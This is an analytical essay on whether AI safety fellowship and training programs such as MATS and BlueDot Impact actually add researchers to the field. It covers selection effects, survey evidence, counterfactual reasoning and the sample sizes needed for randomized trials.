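A program that turns down nearly three quarters of its mentor applicants has some freedom to choose people from other networks, though many of those it rejects may be unsuitable, and each mentor it accepts needs fellows, staff and money. It is harder to know whether a selection committee of people already in the field would recognize good research that looks unfamiliar.

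Trust among founders is a better defense of this pattern. Hobbhahn's account explains why a company like Apollo might begin among people who had worked near each other for months. Neel Nanda adds that founders in this field have to make difficult judgments without a mentor and often without clear feedback. Nanda struggled to think of a successful AI safety organization without at least one highly experienced co-founder.

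This evidence leaves out groups that trusted each other and failed, because MATS counts only founders whose organizations are still active. Trust at the start also doesn't justify hiring from the same circle forever. Once Apollo had an agenda and money, it could test a stranger's work in the ordinary way. Habryka thinks judging strangers' work gets harder as a field grows, because more applicants learn to imitate what employers want. Another commenter replied that investment banks and trading firms face the same problem and manage well enough, though they get faster feedback about who is good.

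The argument that the field must staff itself first fits the early years well, when the field was so small that it could hardly send most of its trainees elsewhere and still grow. The field is now much larger, but it can't absorb everyone who wants to join. Kidd gives growth rates of 1.8-fold a year for applications from fellows and 1.25-fold for working researchers. At those rates, applications would rise almost sixfold in three years, while the number of working researchers would only roughly double.

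The shortage is therefore now of organizations that can employ trainees, rather than of trainees themselves. Kidd proposes creating more founders, which would send even more people back into the community. Another option is to place more alumni in universities, ordinary companies and public agencies. Both would make room for new fellows, but the second would also expose more alumni to colleagues who don't share their assumptions. There is no way to tell whether the return flow is already falling as the field matures without figures for each year's alumni at the same point in their careers.

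### Are company jobs integration or dependence?

One commenter on Kidd's essay argued that Berkeley nonprofits and Anthropic are closer than they seem, which would make a move from such a nonprofit to the company weaker evidence of integration. AI safety nonprofits don't sell anything, so they judge their success by the reactions of funders, AI companies and the people they respect in the Bay Area. The commenter also thought that Coefficient Giving's outlook was closely related to Anthropic's and that the companies already had much of the field's prestige. If so, counting company staff as outsiders raises the E–I index even though few new ideas come in.

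The same commenter asked why scarce charitable money should make recruitment easier for some of the world's richest companies. The answer depends on whether the work would happen without that money. A company can afford to train its own engineers, but it may not train people to study risks that could delay a product. Kidd accepted that close ties between well-paid company staff and nonprofit funders could create echo chambers. MATS requires people to declare and address conflicts of interest, including those involving partners, frequent collaborators and colleagues at the same organization. Such rules can prevent favoritism in a particular decision but can't do much about assumptions that everyone involved shares.

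In a comment on *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, a critic argued that encouraging people to join AI companies had weakened safety and governance research at universities. In the critic's view, idealistic researchers who might have accepted academic salaries felt free to join the companies instead, and funders lost interest in academia. The critic thought this had left too few independent experts to challenge companies or advise governments.

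The placement evidence partly supports this account. More alumni of the spring 2024 extension wanted to work at safety organizations than in academia, and only a minority of each program's alumni seem to be at universities. But there is no earlier baseline to show whether that share has fallen. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that safety is now a very popular topic and that academia has no shortage of students. Universities may be gaining students while losing the senior people who could speak independently about the companies.

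The biggest drawback of company jobs is the loss of independence. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that a large group of policy, communications and legal staff checked research papers for unflattering implications. Researchers avoided some projects because they didn't expect permission to publish. Habryka believes that safety staff at frontier companies have also made many people understate the risks. That is harder to prove, since someone who works at a company may have become more optimistic after seeing the models up close.

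A job that looks like a good placement can stop looking like one after the person takes it. Between 2018 and 2020, one of the commenters helped the Machine Intelligence Research Institute recruit people at workshops on AI risk. The clearest effect was on a participant who seemed uninterested in AI safety at first, decided to work on it, and a few months later left a job outside machine learning to do capabilities work at OpenAI. Kidd estimated that only about 2 percent of MATS alumni do capabilities work at frontier companies, but pointed out that OpenAI had a better reputation among safety researchers at the time of those workshops, and that companies hiring alumni today could lose their good reputations too.

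The community's own jobs can make it easier to leave a company when that happens. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI over concerns about its conduct and, according to the critic of company careers, at least temporarily gave up 85 percent of the family's net worth to remain free to criticize it. Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development and now employs Thomas Larsen. Few people could afford that choice, and even fewer would make it without an independent organization where they could continue their work.

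## Would the alumni have ended up there anyway?

Many alumni probably would have, but nobody has published a measurement of how many. The programs choose people who already want to work on AI safety and have useful skills, so they have a fair chance of reaching the field on their own. A program's effect is the difference between what its alumni do and what they would have done without it, which evaluators call the counterfactual. Suppose 80 of 100 fellows work in AI safety two years later. With that same 80 percent placement share, the program could have added five people to the field, if 75 of the 80 would have got there anyway, or 50 people, if only 30 would have.

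In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, checked what 17 programs publish about their results, including MATS, ARENA, BlueDot Impact and Horizon. He found that none had published a comparison with people who didn't take part, and that the programs that mention the counterfactual only ask participants about it. In the comments on the post, Kidd wrote that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but had never shared the results publicly.

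### Whom the programs choose

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applications and 126 offers for the summer 2026 program, an offer rate of 5.7 percent. Mentors considered about 800 of the applicants, and 189 made at least one mentor's ranked list. Competition has increased since summer 2024. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 1,184 completed applications for that program's 90 places, or about 13 per place, compared with 18 per place for the 120 places planned in summer 2026. If the newest fellows do better than earlier ones, stricter selection could explain it even if the program is no better.

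MATS also selects for commitment. It asks applicants to rank the risks from AI and scores how closely their ranking matches a reference order. In MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, 15.1 percent of applicants in the top fifth on this score made a mentor's list, compared with 3.8 percent of those in the bottom fifth. Pay is another filter. Kidd has argued that programs should pay less than technology internships, because accepting a lower salary is a "costly signal" that someone shares the program's values. Selecting for commitment may be a sensible way to choose fellows, but it favors people who would have tried hard to enter the field anyway.

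Some applicants don't give up after one rejection. About a quarter of MATS's summer 2026 applicants had applied before, and 15.2 percent of them made a mentor's list, compared with 6.2 percent of first-time applicants, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*

Earlier experience in the field is harder to measure. About an eighth of the fellows in Clay's LinkedIn data had done another fellowship first. MATS found that the number of ways applicants had been involved in AI safety barely predicted who made a list, but a raw count gives a weekend course much the same weight as a year of research. MATS (2026) found that references from AI safety organizations predicted selection better than other kinds of references, which suggests that many successful applicants already knew someone in the field. Kidd wrote in an earlier comment that even the rejected applicants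 include proficient researchers and engineers, and that some of them have done safety research. MATS doesn't seem to have published the share of its fellows who had done safety research before the program.

It is also unclear how many fellows came through student groups. In 2023, MATS aimed some of its advertising at campus AI safety groups. But when someone suggested that university effective altruism clubs had been the main way into alignment work, Kidd replied that this "seems quite wrong" from MATS's perspective. The median fellow is 27, which means many left college years ago, though some may have joined a club while there.

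### What alumni say

MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024, and fewer than half replied. Of the roughly 39 respondents who had passed a first interview, 8 percent, or about three people, said the program had not helped them get through hiring rounds. Nearly half said it had improved their research or technical skills, and 38 percent said it had given them credentials that employers could recognize.

These answers are about whether the program helped, not what would have happened without it. A fellow can be right that MATS improved their interviews even if they would probably have gotten the same job, or a similar one, anyway. Alumni can't observe the career they would have had otherwise. Grateful alumni may also be more likely to answer, and respondents know that the program will read what they write.

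The survey's question about publications came closer to measuring the program's effect. MATS reported that 78 percent of respondents thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. This figure is hard to use because it combines the two answers, and someone who sees a one-in-ten chance can honestly say "possibly". Another 10 percent said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14 percent said by one to six months.

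Thirty percent of alumni would have taken part without any stipend. Thomas-Walters considers this possibly the most important number in the survey, since people willing to do a research fellowship unpaid are the most likely to have entered the field anyway. That is a good reason to doubt the 78 percent, but even willing people need a mentor to do research, and Kidd defends MATS largely on the grounds that good mentors are scarce. Kidd thinks the realistic alternative for most fellows is to move to a research hub on a grant and hope that a mentor answers their emails.

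A few respondents described what they might have done otherwise. One thought they would have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job. Another said that without MATS they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research at all, and wasn't sure that the change was for the better. This second respondent clearly said that the program changed their path, and would count as a success in a placement share.

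In MATS's 2025 survey, 32 people credited the program with better skills and 30 with a stronger résumé. MATS's unsigned analysis of the survey concludes that connections and résumés mattered most, although skills had the most mentions. The distinction affects a placement's value, because a fellow who has learned to do better research adds something to the field, while a better résumé may only decide which of two similar candidates gets the job.

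### What draws people into the field

In 2023, Coefficient Giving asked a broader question of 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Respondents listed the four most important influences on their careers, without any suggested answers. As Bergal reports in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, 60 percent named at least one program or organization that Bergal's team was funding. University groups were the most common answer, at 25 percent (82 people), followed by 80,000 Hours at 20 percent and effective altruism conferences at 12 percent. Eleven percent named Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing, and 2 percent (six people) named MATS.

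Bergal warns that these figures may be skewed. Coefficient Giving found respondents ad hoc, partly through organizations that do field-building themselves. Respondents may also have thought of its grantees because they knew who was asking. The answers mostly reflect events from 2020 to 2022, so Bergal advises against treating them as current.

The survey also mainly reached people who had entered the field or were close to it. It left out students who spent two years in the same university groups and then went into banking. Without them, there is no way to tell whether the groups changed many people's plans or mostly attracted students who were already heading for AI safety.

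The 2 percent figure is weak evidence of how MATS affects its own fellows. The program was about a year old at the end of 2022, so few of the 329 could have been alumni, and Bergal doesn't say how many were. Most people also reach MATS fairly late in their path, and people asked about their influences may name whatever first caught their interest. Even Kidd, who now runs MATS, ranked its research phase last in a list of seven influences that Bergal also published, with a university effective altruism group first.

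Some of the testimonials Bergal collected describe help that sped up a career more than it changed its direction. Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, would probably have reached the field anyway but says a career grant and the GovAI fellowship got him there much faster. Bergal chose these people because they seem to be doing valuable work, so their stories show how a program can help but not how often it does.

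### BlueDot's hundred careers

80,000 Hours uses BlueDot Impact to show how much a small team can achieve. Almost 1,000 of the more than 7,000 people BlueDot had reached were working full time in AI safety. 80,000 Hours argues that if taking a course left "each of those people around 10% more likely" to enter the field, BlueDot deserves credit for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers.

"Those people" are the nearly 1,000 who already have jobs, not all 7,000. The phrase "10% more likely" is also ambiguous, since it could mean ten percentage points or a tenth more than before. Using round numbers, the possible meanings give very different results:

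| What the 10 percent means | Calculation | Careers credited |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten of the 1,000 would not otherwise be in the field | 1,000 × 0.10 | 100 |
| The course made each person's chance 1.1 times as high | 1,000 − 1,000 ÷ 1.1 | 91 |
| The course added ten percentage points for all 7,000 | 7,000 × 0.10 | 700 |

The first two are roughly equivalent, and 80,000 Hours evidently meant something like them. The third would mean that only 300 of the 7,000, about 4 percent, would have joined the field on their own. That is hard to believe, because about 5 percent of participants in BlueDot's 2022 alignment course were already working on AI safety when they started.

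The 10 percent is an assumption, which 80,000 Hours presents as modest, and the result is proportional to it. If 1 percent of the 1,000 would otherwise be doing something else, BlueDot gets credit for 10 careers, and if 30 percent would, it gets credit for 300. 80,000 Hours adds in a footnote that a full calculation would also need to include alumni who take jobs later and those who eventually leave.

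One way to check the assumption is to look at the 2022 course, which admitted 342 people, 18 of whom already worked on AI safety. By early 2024, 123 did so more or less full time, an increase of 105. Of these, 85 had said when they applied that they wanted to enter the field, and 20 had not. The organizers believe that most of the 20 would not be in AI safety without the course. If none of them would be, that is 16 percent of the 123, somewhat above the assumed 10 percent.

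This estimate could be wrong in either direction. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and some of the 20 might have become interested in AI safety because of it. Some of the 85 might have lost interest without the course, since plenty of people never carry out their career plans. Jamie Bernardi, who helped run the course, has acknowledged that "people take your course because they're already interested in the topic".

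BlueDot Impact has since grown, and its *About us* page reports more than 10,000 people trained and a staff of 20. Its home page advertises that 25 percent of graduates "land impactful roles" within six months of finishing a course. That is well above the one in seven implied by 80,000 Hours' figures, perhaps because BlueDot counts only people who complete a course or includes jobs outside AI safety. Neither figure shows what effect the courses had, because neither comes with a comparison group.

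### Would someone else have taken the job?

Even a fellow who would not have entered alignment without the program may not add to the field. Thomas-Walters points out that a placement adds to the field only if the employer would not otherwise have found someone equally good. If a program places 20 people who would otherwise have worked in other fields, but employers could have filled half of those jobs with equally good candidates, the field gains 10 people.

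This is a serious concern for junior research jobs, because the fellowships now train more people than the field has new posts for. 80,000 Hours replies that a job with hundreds of applicants may still have only a few strong ones, and that the gap between the best and the second best is often large. Both can be true if replacements are easy to find for a first research job but hard to find for a team leader. One commenter added that programs save employers from screening candidates themselves, which has some value even if the same number of people get hired.

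Only employers can say who their next choice would have been. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they fill a role, what they would have done if the successful candidate hadn't applied and who the other finalists were.

### Following the people who missed out

The easiest improvement would be to find out what happened to rejected applicants. Programs already have their names and application scores, and LinkedIn often shows where they work. If 80 percent of fellows and 60 percent of rejected applicants later worked in AI safety, the program's effect would probably be at most 20 percentage points, since the rejected group was presumably weaker to begin with. Programs would need the applicants' consent or another legal basis to use their data.

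Thomas-Walters proposes reducing that bias with a regression discontinuity design, a standard method in education and economics that tests for a sudden jump in outcomes at the acceptance cutoff. Applicants just above the cutoff should be nearly the same as those just below it, so if many more of the accepted applicants are working full time on AI safety 18 months later, the program is the likely reason.

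The method works best when scores near the cutoff are mostly noise, and the evidence suggests they are. A senior researcher rated 60 junior AI safety researchers and later rated them again. One of the two who turned out strongest had first been rated "below average". At MATS, information in applications explained 8 to 34 percent of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. This link is weak partly because mentors rate only the people who got in, who are all fairly strong.

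This design would still be awkward to use at MATS. MATS uses its numerical score only to decide which applicants go forward to the mentors. Those who barely make that cutoff almost never make a mentor's list, so comparing them with applicants just below it would show almost nothing about the fellowship. Each stream then makes its own ranking, so there is no single cutoff for getting a place. The best available comparison is between the 126 people who got offers in 2026 and the 63 on the waiting list.

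Borderline applicants may also be the wrong people to study. Someone who works on ML4Good wrote that its bootcamps exist mainly for the best three participants in a group of 15, who often achieve more than the other 12 together. When another commenter made a similar point about fellowships, Thomas-Walters replied that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to reach the field without a program. A study of borderline applicants would help a funder decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, but it couldn't show whether the program should exist.

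Many rejected applicants apply to MATS again, and others go to LASR Labs or Pivotal, so the comparison group includes people who got similar training. If a fellowship raises a person's chance of a safety job by 20 percentage points, and a quarter of the comparison group gets the same benefit from another program, the measured difference falls to 15 points.

### Choosing fellows by lottery

The most convincing test would be to admit half of a group of qualified applicants at random. The two halves would then differ only by chance, so any large difference in their later careers would be due to the program. A commenter with a background in global health suggested that MATS try this for one round.

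Kidd gave three main objections. Advanced AI may be only a few years away, so a slightly weaker cohort could be a significant loss, especially if it wasted the time of the best mentors. The mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and MATS can't make them accept people they don't want. The most important results, such as new organizations, usually appear 6 to 18 months after the program.

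Kidd also gave arguments for running a trial. MATS might be choosing fellows badly without knowing it, and good evidence could persuade mentors to choose differently. A panel of experts could judge the fellows' research at the end of the program, which would give an early result. A trial might also help funders compare fellowships with other ways of spending money on AI safety, though Kidd doubted the overall benefit would be very large.

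The objection about mentors is weaker than it looks. In 2026, mentors ranked 189 people for 126 offers, so MATS could have held a lottery among applicants whom at least one mentor was already willing to consider, though some mentors would have lost their first choice. The commenter who suggested the trial admitted it would be a bit unfair if the best applicant lost a place by chance. Another replied that the order among good applicants is mostly noise and that a lottery is fair if everyone knows the rules in advance. Thomas-Walters said the point about urgency favors looking up past applicants, which wouldn't disrupt any cohort.

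Kidd also said that MATS's main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, rather than to recruit only those who would never have made it otherwise. That affects when a study should measure results. If a fellowship gets people into jobs a year sooner and changes nothing else, a study would find a large effect after 12 months but none after three years. Recording how long each person takes to get a first job would capture the time saved.

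### How many people a trial needs

A trial with 120 people in each group, about the size of MATS's summer 2026 cohort, could reliably detect only a large effect. "Reliably" here means that the trial would have an 80 percent chance of finding a real difference, and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if there was none. If half of the people who weren't admitted end up in the field anyway, the smallest difference it could reliably detect is about

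2.8 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 120 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 120) = 2.8 × 0.0645 = 0.18,

or 18 percentage points. The square root is the typical size of a difference that arises by chance alone. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which keeps false alarms at 5 percent, and 0.84, which gives the 80 percent chance of success. The program would therefore have to raise the share in AI safety from 50 to about 68 percent.

| People in each group | Smallest difference the trial could reliably detect |
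|---|---|
| 60 | 26 points |
| 120 | 18 points |
| 392 | 10 points |
| 1,568 | 5 points |

The first row shows what would remain of a 120-person trial if only half of each group answered a follow-up survey, as happened with MATS's extension fellows. Comparing the 126 people with offers in 2026 to the 63 on the waiting list would do a little better, since it could reliably detect a difference of about 22 points. Some effects are that large. The Harvard study of public service fellowships found a 30-point difference in the year after the program. But a fellowship that raised the share by 10 points would be well worth having, and a trial of one MATS cohort would probably fail to detect an effect of that size.

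A trial that finds no clear difference also doesn't prove that a program doesn't work. With 120 people in each group, if the share in AI safety were five percentage points higher among fellows than in the comparison group, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 18.

Thomas-Walters therefore suggests combining data from several programs, which would give a more precise average but make it harder to judge any single program. The programs would first have to agree on what counts as a safety job. They would also have to match their lists of applicants, because someone whom MATS rejects and LASR Labs accepts would otherwise be counted as both rejected and accepted.
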